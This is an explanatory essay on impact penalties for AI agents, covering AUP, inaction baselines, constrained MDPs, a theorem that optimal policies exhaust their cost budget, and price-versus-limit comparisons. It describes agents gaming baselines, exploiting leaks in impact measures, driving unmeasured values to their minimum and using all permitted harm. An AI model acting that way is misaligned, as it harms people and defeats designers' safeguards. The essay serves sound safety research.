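# Harm just below the catastrophe threshold: how an optimizer uses the impact it is allowed

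## Impact penalties that tolerate small harm

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score for changing the world. AI safety researchers proposed it as a safeguard for the common situation in which designers give an agent a goal that leaves out most of what people care about, and don't know what they left out. An agent has to change something to be useful, so any workable penalty allows some effects, and some versions aim only to prevent catastrophe. But if a penalty doesn't penalize harm below a certain level, an agent that searches hard for the best plan may cause nearly as much harm as the penalty allows.

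### Side effects and the trouble with lists

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its goal neither requires nor rules out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its objective contains no term for vases and the straight path is a little quicker.

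A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. Software agents raise the same difficulty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, in which a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. The labels are advisory, and they help only with tools that somebody thought to label.

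Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a deeper problem with listing forbidden changes. To decide which changes are "bad" or "important", designers already need detailed knowledge of human values, which they find hard to specify. A list also goes out of date when the agent gains the ability to affect something new.

An impact measure quantifies how much a plan changes the world, whether for better or worse. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the hope that low impact is an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values. If it is, a safeguard based on this measure could still work when attempts to teach the agent those values have failed.

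Values are hard to keep out of an impact measure altogether, though, because somebody has to decide which kinds of change count. Naiff and Goel retell a case in which an agent works out that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison.

### Choosing a baseline

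The designer also has to choose a baseline, the default state against which the impact measure counts changes. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give a form that covers most proposals, which is the reward the designer specified minus λ times the distance between the actual state of the world and the baseline state.

If an impact penalty measures change from the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including the movement of a clock's hands and other people's actions. Most proposals therefore use an inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline,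 so the robot can collect its reward and then lower its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt.

A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment, which removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. It also removes some good reasons to correct the effects of earlier actions. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized immediately for the vase that the wind will knock over, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway. They regard the choice of baseline as unsolved. A figure such as "40 units of impact" has no meaning until designers choose a baseline.

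### Attainable utility preservation

One of the best-known impact measures looks at the agent's own abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the observation that drastic actions tend to make many unrelated goals easier or harder to reach. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. Their method, AUP for short, replaces the task reward with

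R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state of the world, a is the action under consideration, ∅ is doing nothing, and R is the task reward as the designers wrote it. The designers also supply a set of auxiliary goals, numbered by i, which need not resemble anything people want. The attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. PENALTY adds up the changes in attainable utility across all the auxiliary goals. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it turns the penalty into a fraction that doesn't depend on the goals' units. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily this fraction counts against the task reward.

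In an invented example, the robot has three auxiliary goals with attainable utilities of 10, 10 and 5 if it does nothing. Driving through the vase lowers the first to 0 and the second to 9, a total change of 11. Dividing by the original total of 25 gives a penalty of 0.44. Driving around the vase only lowers the second to 9, for a penalty of 0.04. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the weighted penalties are about 0.29 and 0.03. AUP subtracts these from the task reward, so a large enough gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The robot drives around the vase unless the detour loses more than about 0.27 of task reward, in which case it drives through.

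The absolute value bars in the formula mean that AUP penalizes increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply to this.

Turner suggested informally, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, that random goals can protect things people value because abilities are correlated. For example, an agent that dies loses all its abilities at once. Experiments give this some support. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds where the quick way to the reward could wedge a crate in a corner or bump into a person, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent such side effects. The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, which missed most of the effect of disabling the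 switch. Later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in large worlds built from Conway's Game of Life, with a modest loss in task performance.

The method does not work in every case, and much depends on λ. In the grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never finished the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to pick λ for a given safety target and no guarantee on how often the agent will violate that target.

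A simpler penalty on language-model agents had a similarly partial effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalized agents for granting favors that harmed an absent team. Among favors designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became safer partly by helping less.

### From all side effects to catastrophes only

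In the AXRP interview, Turner separated two aims for this research. The practical aim is to keep a robot from breaking things while it does its job. The more ambitious aim is to get something useful from a very capable agent that does not change the world too much, which may be possible even if designers never manage to write down an objective that is safe to maximize.

Some researchers settled for the less ambitious aim of blocking catastrophes while letting lesser harm pass. One reason is that a penalty strict enough to stop every bad side effect would probably stop most useful work too. Another is that value judgments matter most for small harms. *HarvestBench* (2026) gave language-model agents a choice between killing an animal in their path and giving something up to avoid it, and every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Whether that is a fault depends on what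 one thinks animals are owed, so no value-free measure can settle it.

Catastrophes look easier to measure than smaller harms. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* argues that most catastrophes are "objective", meaning bad for almost any goal. For example, an event so traumatic that people could no longer get what they want would also wreck their ability to build red cubes or simply to survive, so a measure could register the loss without any information about human values. The essay conjectures that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If so, a penalty on gaining power would block the worst outcomes and could leave other outcomes unpenalized.

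A comment headed *Human values are complicated and fragile* questions whether avoiding objective catastrophes is enough to protect humans from a powerful optimizer. Most objective catastrophes are also catastrophes for humans, but a powerful agent that searches for ways to reach its goal while avoiding only the objective kind may find one that is still catastrophic for humans.

When presenting AUP in 2018, Turner acknowledged that a safe impact measure might leave the world with unaligned agents, however intelligent, "which do small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". Unaligned agents are those whose goals do not match what people want.

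In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on AI alignment, argued that an AI that is safe only in that it avoids catastrophe is not safe to use for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or making somebody more successful. Dai thought its operators would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction, where harm short of catastrophe is worth accepting. This objection applies even if the impact measure works.

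An agent that has gained no power over its operators cannot stop them from switching it off, so they can end any behavior they dislike. This helps against harm that people notice in time, but does little against damage that is hidden, quick or spread thinly over many people.

By 2021 Turner had become less hopeful about the ambitious aim because of competition between firms, not because of the mathematics. Even with a perfect way to set how much impact an AI may have, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little further, and Turner expected somebody to raise it too far.

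### What the worry is

An impact rule might permit every plan whose measured impact is within some limit and apply no penalty below that limit. The agent then chooses among the permitted plans only by how well they do on the task. It has no reason to stay far below the limit, and if one permitted plan does ten times the harm of another but scores slightly better, the agent picks the more harmful one.

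Whether the agent reaches the impact limit depends on the task. If its best plan needs less impact than the limit allows, the limit changes nothing. If more impact keeps bringing more reward, the agent will use all the impact it is allowed, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a standard class of problems with a cost budget. This requires neither malice nor an error in the impact measure.

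The AUP formula above has no such line, because it penalizes every change in ability, but other designs do. Amodei and colleagues mentioned both options in 2016, a preference for plans with fewer side effects and a limited "budget" of impact. Turner's 2018 version of AUP also included a budget.

### Goodhart's law and cutoffs

Discussions of this worry often invoke Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a true goal but can act only on a proxy for it. The regulator chooses a cutoff and permits every state of the world whose proxy score reaches it.

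Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways for the proxy and the goal to come apart:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors in the proxy.
- **Extremal:** the relationship fails at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own action alters the relationship. Enough windmills in one place will change the wind speeds that justified building them.
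- **Adversarial:** other agents exploit the rule, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

An impact limit is the same kind of rule with the inequality reversed. Measured impact is the proxy, and the designers permit every plan that scores at or below the limit. But harm can accumulate below the limit even without a Goodhart effect in this sense. An agent with a flawless impact measure would still use its whole allowance, because the limit treats all permitted plans the same, however much harm they do.

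Errors in the impact measure make the problem worse. Some plans whose true impact is above the threshold will be scored as just below it, and the agent will tend to favor them because they bring the gains of a more drastic plan. Arbital describes this as pressure on the agent to find any leak in the definition of impact.

### A running example

We can compare remedies using a small numerical example. An agent can choose a plan with any impact x from 0 to 150 units, and it gains 20√x. Catastrophe begins at x = 100. For simplicity, we assume that harm grows in proportion to impact.

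Gain grows with the square root of impact, so returns diminish. The first 25 units of impact bring a gain of 100, and the next 100 takes another 75 units. But the gain never stops rising, so an agent under no rule goes to 150, gains about 245 and causes a catastrophe. If a rule forbids reaching 100 but does not penalize impact below that, the agent prefers a plan at 99, which gains 199, to a plan at 25, which gains 100, and so does nearly four times the harm for about twice the gain.

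Designers can replace the bare limit with a penalty that starts at the first unit of impact, or with one that applies only above an allowance. They can also set the limit at 60 and raise it in steps while they watch what the agent does. They have to allow for measurement error, such as a measured impact of 90 when the true impact is 105, and for uncertainty about whether catastrophe begins at 70 or at 100. Ten agents that each stop at 99 may also exceed the threshold together. Designers can make the agent search less hard, so that it settles for a plan that is good enough, and they can test whether its plans cluster just below the limit.

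## When the best plan sits exactly at the limit

An impact limit binds only if the agent would otherwise go past it, so a designer can start by asking what the agent would do without one. If every best plan is over the limit, the agent has to settle for another plan, usually one exactly at the limit.

In the running example, the agent goes to 150 if nothing stops it. Suppose the designers impose a hard limit at 90, ten units below the catastrophe threshold, with no penalty below the limit. The agent chooses 90 and gains 20√90, or about 190. The limit has prevented a catastrophe, but the agent still does 90% of the harm needed to cause one.

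That result is unsurprising when the agent chooses a single number and more is always better. Real agents choose among complicated courses of action in an uncertain world, where the result holds only under certain conditions.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error under safety limits. Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. At each step the agent takes an action, and that action and the current state of the world determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step brings a reward and a cost. The cost measures something the designers want less of, such as time spent in a dangerous area.

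A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected total reward and cost of a policy π are

J_r(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

J_c(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here r and c are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest J_r among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. An impact limit has this form if the designers use the impact measured at each step as the cost c and the limit as d.

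### The boundary theorem

For problems of this form, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that if every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds the budget, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent may use any policy, and that at least one policy is within the budget.

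The proof mixes two policies. Suppose, contrary to the theorem, that some best permitted policy, the cautious policy, has an impact below d. Let the reckless policy be one that would be best if there were no limit. The theorem assumes that no such policy stays within the limit, so the reckless policy has an impact above d. It also earns strictly more reward than the cautious policy, because otherwise the cautious policy would be best even without the limit, which the same assumption rules out.

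Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start, following the reckless policy with a small probability p and the cautious policy otherwise. This mixture has a higher expected reward than the cautious policy alone. Its expected cost is also higher, but it stays within d if p is small enough, because the cautious policy left some of the budget unused. The mixture is then permitted and earns more than the cautious policy, which was assumed to be the best permitted policy. This is a contradiction, so any best permitted policy must use the whole budget.

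The largest permitted value of p is the unused part of the impact limit divided by the difference in impact between the two plans. In the running example with a limit of 90, suppose the cautious plan has an impact of 60 and gains 155, while the reckless plan has an impact of 150 and gains 245. The unused part of the limit is 30 and the difference in impact is 90, so p can be as high as one third. The mixture then has an average impact of 90 and an average gain of 185, so the plan at 60 is not the best one permitted. An unmixed plan with an impact of 90 gains even more.

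A coin toss is not quite a policy as defined above, because the agent would have to remember how the coin landed. The proof instead uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, again counting later steps for less. A policy's expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Any average of two policies' frequencies is also produced by a single policy, so some policy has the same expected reward and cost as the coin toss.

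The theorem also has a geometric interpretation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of possible frequencies as a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomize. A cost budget cuts a piece off this solid. If the cut removes every point with the highest reward, the best remaining points are on the cut face.

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may not find. A neural network can represent only some policies, and the theorem applies to the network only if one of those does as well as the best of all permitted policies. Training can also get stuck at a policy that no small change would improve.

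A second result in the same paper covers small changes. If the changes that raise reward also tend to raise impact, an agent slightly under the limit can use part of its remaining allowance and gain reward roughly in proportion. At an impact of 80 under a limit of 90, an agent that uses 5 of the remaining 10 units gains about 5.5 in reward. Training that improves a policy in small steps therefore also tends to move it toward the limit.

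### What one more unit of impact is worth

When a limit binds, relaxing it by one unit would raise the agent's reward by an amount called the Lagrange multiplier, often written as λ. λ is zero when the limit doesn't bind. In the running example, λ is 10/√x, the slope of the gain curve at the limit.

| Limit | Impact the agent chooses | Gain | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 60 | 155 | 1.29 |
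| 90 | 90 | 190 | 1.05 |
| 160 | 150 | 245 | 0 |

Raising the limit from 90 to 91 would therefore bring the agent about 1.05 more. The λ in the AUP formula is also a rate of exchange between impact and reward, but the designers set that rate and the agent then chooses how much impact to have. With a hard limit, the designers set the maximum impact, which determines the rate.

The multiplier λ measures the agent's incentive to push against the limit. If λ is 0.01, the agent gives up only about 0.1 of reward by staying 10 units below the limit, so a mild preference for caution would be enough to keep it there. If λ is 50, a flaw in the impact measure that hides one unit of impact lets the agent gain 50 in reward. Designers can estimate λ by training the same agent under two nearby limits and dividing the difference in reward by the difference between the limits.

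They can also compare λ with the harm each unit of impact does to other people. Suppose that harm is 1.5 units, on the same scale as the gain. In the running example, every unit of impact beyond about 44 then does more harm than it adds in gain. The agent still goes to 90, because the limit doesn't penalize it for any of this harm.

### When the agent stops short

Sometimes the agent doesn't need its whole allowance. A robot that has to move one box gains nothing from having more impact than the move requires. If the gain in the running example stopped rising at 40, a limit of 90 would be irrelevant.

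*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task close to this case, in which a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. The cost limit was near the average cost of an agent trained with no limit, which made the task "almost constraint free". The paper's own method eventually earned about as much reward as the unlimited agent, but some of the older methods did much worse. So a limit that barely restricts an agent can still make it more cautious than it needs to be.

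Harm may also bring no reward. A robot gains nothing by leaving its path to break a vase, so it won't use up its impact allowance that way. But a limit alone gives it no reason to avoid vases on its path. If two routes are equally quick and one goes through a vase, the robot is indifferent between them. The boundary theorem doesn't apply here because one of the best plans is already permitted, and whether the vase survives depends on how the robot breaks ties.

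The available plans may also leave a gap below the limit. Suppose the only plans have impacts of 40 and 120, and the limit is 90. If the limit applies to each plan separately, the agent has to choose the plan with an impact of 40, which leaves 50 units of allowed impact unused.

If the limit applies only to average impact, as it does in a constrained Markov decision process, the agent can choose the plan whose impact is 120 with probability 5/8 and the plan whose impact is 40 otherwise. Its average impact is then exactly 90, and its average gain rises from 126 to 184, but it causes a catastrophe more than half the time. A limit meant to prevent catastrophe therefore has to apply to every outcome.

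When the agent can't mix plans, gaps protect people, but this protection may not last. A gap may exist only because the agent hasn't thought of the plans that would fill it. If a longer search finds a plan at 88 with the gain the curve predicts, the agent will switch to it from the plan at 40.

### Measured impact and real harm

Under the conditions of the boundary theorem, the impact measure that the designers wrote down rises to the limit. Concluding that real harm rises too requires the further assumption that more measured impact means more harm. The running example assumes this. But an impact measure usually counts improvements as well as damage, so an agent could use its whole allowance to build a bridge that everybody wanted.

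An impact limit caps the total impact but doesn't determine which changes the agent makes. The agent fills its allowance with whatever brings the most reward per unit of measured impact. Suppose a company's agent has a limit of 90 units and can either build a depot, which brings 2.0 of reward per unit, or dump waste in a river, which brings 2.1. It will use all 90 units on dumping waste. If the depot brought 2.2, the agent would use all 90 on the depot and leave the river alone, and the measured impact would still be 90.

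Some harm may not count toward the limit. In one standard task from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals in an area with eight hazards and one vase. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the hazards add to the cost but the vase does not. A robot that uses exactly its cost budget therefore has the same cost whether or not it hit the vase.

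*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to things that an objective leaves out. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

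The proof resembles the argument about an unused budget. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward. It has no reason to stop before the unmentioned attribute reaches its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very bad. Their second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the minimum is low enough and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition, because as the robot keeps trading one attribute for another, people value each further gain less and mind each further loss more.

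Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes those two, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair. If the system maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. An even split among all four would give 20.

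The first theorem depends on the assumption that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. This is plausible for content diversity, since feed slots not used for variety can go to something more profitable, but less plausible for a vase in another room, since breaking it frees no resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that must keep every attribute its objective leaves out exactly as it was. If the objective values the included attributes as people do, any gain on the objective is also a gain for people. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to enforce over a large and unknown set of attributes.

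A limit meant only to prevent catastrophe is much looser. The agent can reduce the attributes that the impact measure registers until measured impact reaches the limit. The limit doesn't apply to attributes that the measure misses, so the agent can reduce those to their minimum instead of stopping at the limit.

### Evidence from trained agents

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient* tested its training method on the Safety-Gymnasium task with the eight hazards. Each policy update has two parts. One raises reward while holding cost roughly constant, and the other moves cost toward the budget from either side. If the agent is safely below its budget, the method raises the agent's cost by design.

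This method earned the most reward and stayed closest to the limit. Two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well inside the limit and earned less. Because the new method is designed to push cost up, its closeness to the limit doesn't show that ordinary training would end up there. The comparison covers only one task, but it does suggest that CRPO and ESPO could have earned more reward by using more of the allowed cost.

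Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared five methods on four tasks with a cost budget of 25. They count a result as better when its reward is higher and its cost is closer to 25, so they treat a cost far below the budget as a shortcoming. Their own method, ACPO, changes the budget during training to avoid overly cautious policies. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost.

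| Method | CarGoal1 | CarCircle1 | PointGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 26.50 / 26.90 | 14.01 / 24.30 | 22.41 / 26.72 | 27.08 / 1.12 |
| PPO-Lag | 20.68 / 21.02 | 13.11 / 151.56 | 23.26 / 33.52 | 24.78 / 91.98 |
| IPO | 25.52 / 27.51 | 13.94 / 26.75 | 20.80 / 27.88 | 31.51 / 6.24 |
| CPO | 19.79 / 27.69 | 13.81 / 35.06 | 17.21 / 26.43 | 32.69 / 12.88 |
| CRPO | 22.61 / 30.41 | 13.38 / 33.24 | 17.78 / 29.92 | 32.75 / 109.07 |

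Eight of the twenty costs are within 3 units of the budget of 25, so there is some clustering, but fifteen are above the budget. These methods target the limit and often exceed it, so designers can't assume that an agent's harm will stay within the limit they chose.

In the two Circle tasks, where the robot earns reward by moving around a circle, more harm didn't always bring more reward. In PointCircle1, CPO and CRPO earned almost the same reward, although CRPO's cost was about eight times as high. In CarCircle1, ACPO had the highest reward and the lowest cost. The extra harm seems to come from poor control, so an agent that was better at the task could probably have avoided it without losing reward. The PointCircle1 comparison is rough, because CRPO's results there varied a great deal between training runs.

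Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands under eight separate cost limits, each set at 2. Only three of the costs were closely related to the reward, and the other five stayed near zero. This fits the theory, since the agent gains nothing by using allowances that don't help with its task. Even the three relevant costs stayed below 2 for every method. ACPO earned the highest reward, and its highest cost was 1.69.

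### Weak and strong optimizers

The boundary theorem describes an agent that finds the best permitted policy. The agents in these experiments are weaker and miss the limit in both directions. Some leave part of their harm budget unused because they never find the plans that would use it well, and others exceed it because they can't control how much harm they cause. A better optimizer would cause less harm that brings no reward and use more of its budget when that increases reward. Where harm brings reward, it should therefore end up closer to the limit than these agents did.

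Stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse for people. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in many small simulated worlds on a reward that approximated the true one, and varied how hard the agents optimized. In only 19.3% of the experiments was the true reward lower under the strongest optimization than at some weaker level.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study much more capable agents with fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such objective produces catastrophic outcomes, while simple or random behavior is safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If this agent acted randomly, it would probably cause only small problems, because even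 getting a change accepted takes considerable skill.

Low impact in a test is therefore hard to interpret. An agent that uses only half of its allowed impact may have no use for the rest, or it may have failed to find the plans that would use it. In the second case, a more capable version of the agent will do more harm under the same limit.

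## Hard limits, free allowances and smooth penalties compared

A hard limit lets the agent choose whichever action scores best below the limit. Designers could instead penalize impact, so that every unit of it lowers the agent's score. Some penalties restrain a weak agent but let a stronger version of the same agent cause a catastrophe.

Most proposals take one of four forms. In the running example, where x is measured impact, they could look like this:

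- A hard limit forbids every plan with x above 90 and charges nothing below that.
- A free allowance charges nothing for the first 80 units and 2 for each unit after them.
- A constant price charges 2 for every unit, starting with the first. AUP works this way, with λ as the price.
- A steepening penalty charges more for each unit than for the one before it. A quadratic penalty of 0.04x² is one example. Another is a logarithmic barrier, which adds 50·ln(90 − x) to the agent's score. This term falls without end as x approaches 90, so no gain is large enough to pay for reaching the limit.

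### Where the agent stops

Let G(x) be the agent's gain and P(x) the penalty. The agent picks the x that maximizes G(x) − P(x). One more unit of impact is worth using as long as it adds more to the gain than to the penalty, so the agent stops where the two slopes are equal:

G′(x) = P′(x)

The plan where the gain's slope equals the penalty's slope is the best one if the gain's slope is higher before that point and lower after it. In the running example, the gain's slope is 10/√x, which falls as x increases.

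With a constant penalty of 2 per unit of impact, the condition is 10/√x = 2, so √x = 5 and x = 25. The agent gains 100 and incurs a total penalty of 50.

The quadratic penalty has a slope of 0.08x. Setting 10/√x = 0.08x gives x√x = 125, so the agent again stops at 25.

The barrier's slope is 50/(90 − x), which is small at first and grows without bound as x approaches 90. The condition becomes 90 − x = 5√x, so the agent stops at about 53.

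With the free allowance, the penalty's slope jumps from 0 to 2 at x = 80. The gain's slope there is about 1.12, which is between those two values, so the agent stops at exactly 80. It would also stop there if its gain were half or one and a half times as large. A free allowance therefore concentrates harm at its edge, just as a hard limit does.

Now suppose the agent gets better at searching for plans and can get twice as much gain from any amount of impact. Its gain is now 40√x, with a slope of 20/√x. The table gives the impact it chooses under each rule with the original gain, twice that gain, and ten times that gain.

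| Rule | Original gain | Doubled | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Free allowance of 80, then 2 per unit | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Constant price of 2 | 25 | 100 | 150 |
| Quadratic penalty, 0.04x² | 25 | 40 | 116 |
| Barrier, 50·ln(90 − x) | 53 | 69 | 85 |

The constant price and the quadratic penalty looked like the most cautious rules, but the constant price fails when the gain doubles. Because the gain grows with the square root of impact, doubling it at every level of impact quadruples the impact at which the marginal gain equals the price. The agent's impact therefore rises from 25 to 100, the catastrophe threshold. Naiff and Goel warn that the range of penalty weights that are both safe and useful may be unstable. Here, a price of 2 is inside that range before the gain doubles and outside it afterwards.

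The quadratic penalty keeps the agent below the threshold at higher gains because its slope grows with impact. At x = 100, each further unit of impact adds 8 to the penalty, so the agent reaches the threshold only when its gain is eight times the original.

The barrier is the only smooth penalty in the table that never lets the agent reach 100. But as the gain grows, the agent's distance from the limit of 90 shrinks from about 37 units to 21 and then to 5. With a hundred times the original gain, it would be half a unit, so a barrier works like a hard limit for a strong enough optimizer.

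The barrier performs poorly at the start partly because its weight is small. With a weight of 130 instead of 50, the agent would also begin at 25, then rise to about 46 when its gain doubles and about 78 when its gain is ten times as large. So the quadratic penalty restrains the agent slightly better after a modest improvement, but the barrier restrains it much better after a large one.

A smooth penalty keeps the agent away from the line only as long as its slope keeps pace with what the agent can gain, so smoothness alone achieves little. Suppose the designers keep the allowance of 80 but change the penalty above it to 0.1(x − 80)², which has no sudden jump in slope. The first unit over the allowance then adds almost no penalty, so the agent always takes it. The agent stops at about 85, or at about 91 if its gain doubles.

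### Prices and quantities

Economists have compared prices and limits for decades, mostly as ways to control pollution. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) starts from the case of complete knowledge, where the two are interchangeable because a planner can either order a certain output or set the price at which producers will choose it.

In the running example, a limit of 90 and a penalty of about 1.05 per unit (the Lagrange multiplier λ at that limit) both lead the agent to an impact of 90. If the agent's gain then doubles, its impact stays at 90 under the limit but rises to 150 under the penalty. To keep it at 90, the designers would have had to double the penalty per unit too, which they could do only if they knew what the agent had become able to do.

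Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would get them from the cheapest providers, but nobody would know in advance how many planes would turn up. Ordering a fixed number would cost more but would still be better, because too few flights would be a disaster.

The argument for a limit is strongest when harm jumps at a threshold. Pizer (2003) tested this in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, using a model of the world economy in which damage rises steeply beyond three degrees of warming. In earlier simulations, where damage rose more gradually, the best tax on emissions had been worth nearly $350 billion and the best cap only $70 billion. With steep damage, the best cap could outperform the best tax, but never by more than 10%.

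A cap on a harmful substance can guarantee that the amount stays below a threshold, which a price can't do. But as Pizer explains, a cap on carbon dioxide emissions doesn't control temperature directly. In the model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually causes anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.4 degrees of warming, so even a strict cap can't guarantee that warming stays below three degrees. Similarly, an impact limit can't guarantee that true impact stays below a threshold when measured impact differs from it.

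The 10% figure does not apply to AI agents, because the emitters in Pizer's model do not become ten times better at profiting from emissions in a single upgrade, as an AI agent might. A price fails worst when the regulated party changes that much.

### When no price gives a moderate result

A constant penalty per unit of impact can make an agent prefer a moderate amount only if returns diminish. Suppose every unit of impact brings the same gain, a. With a penalty of p per unit, the agent's score for x units is (a − p)x. If p is even slightly above a, the best choice is x = 0, and if p is even slightly below a, the best choice is the maximum of 150. At p = a the agent is indifferent between all amounts. No value of p makes it prefer 40, although a limit of 40 would stop it there and a quadratic penalty could too.

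The same thing can happen with a short list of plans. Suppose the agent can do nothing, carry out a plan with an impact of 40 and a gain of 50, or carry out one with an impact of 120 and a gain of 240. If the penalty is a fixed amount per unit of impact, the agent does nothing when that amount is above 2 and chooses the plan with an impact of 120 when it is below 2. It never chooses the plan with an impact of 40, because gain per unit of impact is higher between 40 and 120 than between 0 and 40. It does choose that plan under a hard limit of 90 or a quadratic penalty of 0.02x².

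Designers who tune a penalty weight may therefore get no warning before the AI's impact becomes dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They pointed out that a million reductions might change nothing and the next one might take the AI past the safe range to dangerous impact. There may also be no safe range, if every action the AI could take has large effects that it can predict.

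Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove that this can happen even when the gain curve is smooth. In the terms used here, an impact of I between 0 and 1 brings a gain of 1 − √(1 − I²), so the gain rises faster as impact increases. Any penalty below 1 per unit of impact leads to the maximum impact, and any penalty above 1 leads to none. Weitzman had noted the general problem in a footnote, writing that without diminishing returns, there may be no price at which a producer would choose certain levels of output.

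Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

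Their preferred alternative is a penalty weight that adjusts during training, rising while the agent is over the limit and falling while it is under. On the same task, this method hit the target with 15 of 20 settings, and its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. An adjustable weight also handles the doubled gain, since it would rise from 1.05 to 2.11 and hold the agent at 90. But this makes the penalty act like a limit, so the agent's harm again ends up at that limit.

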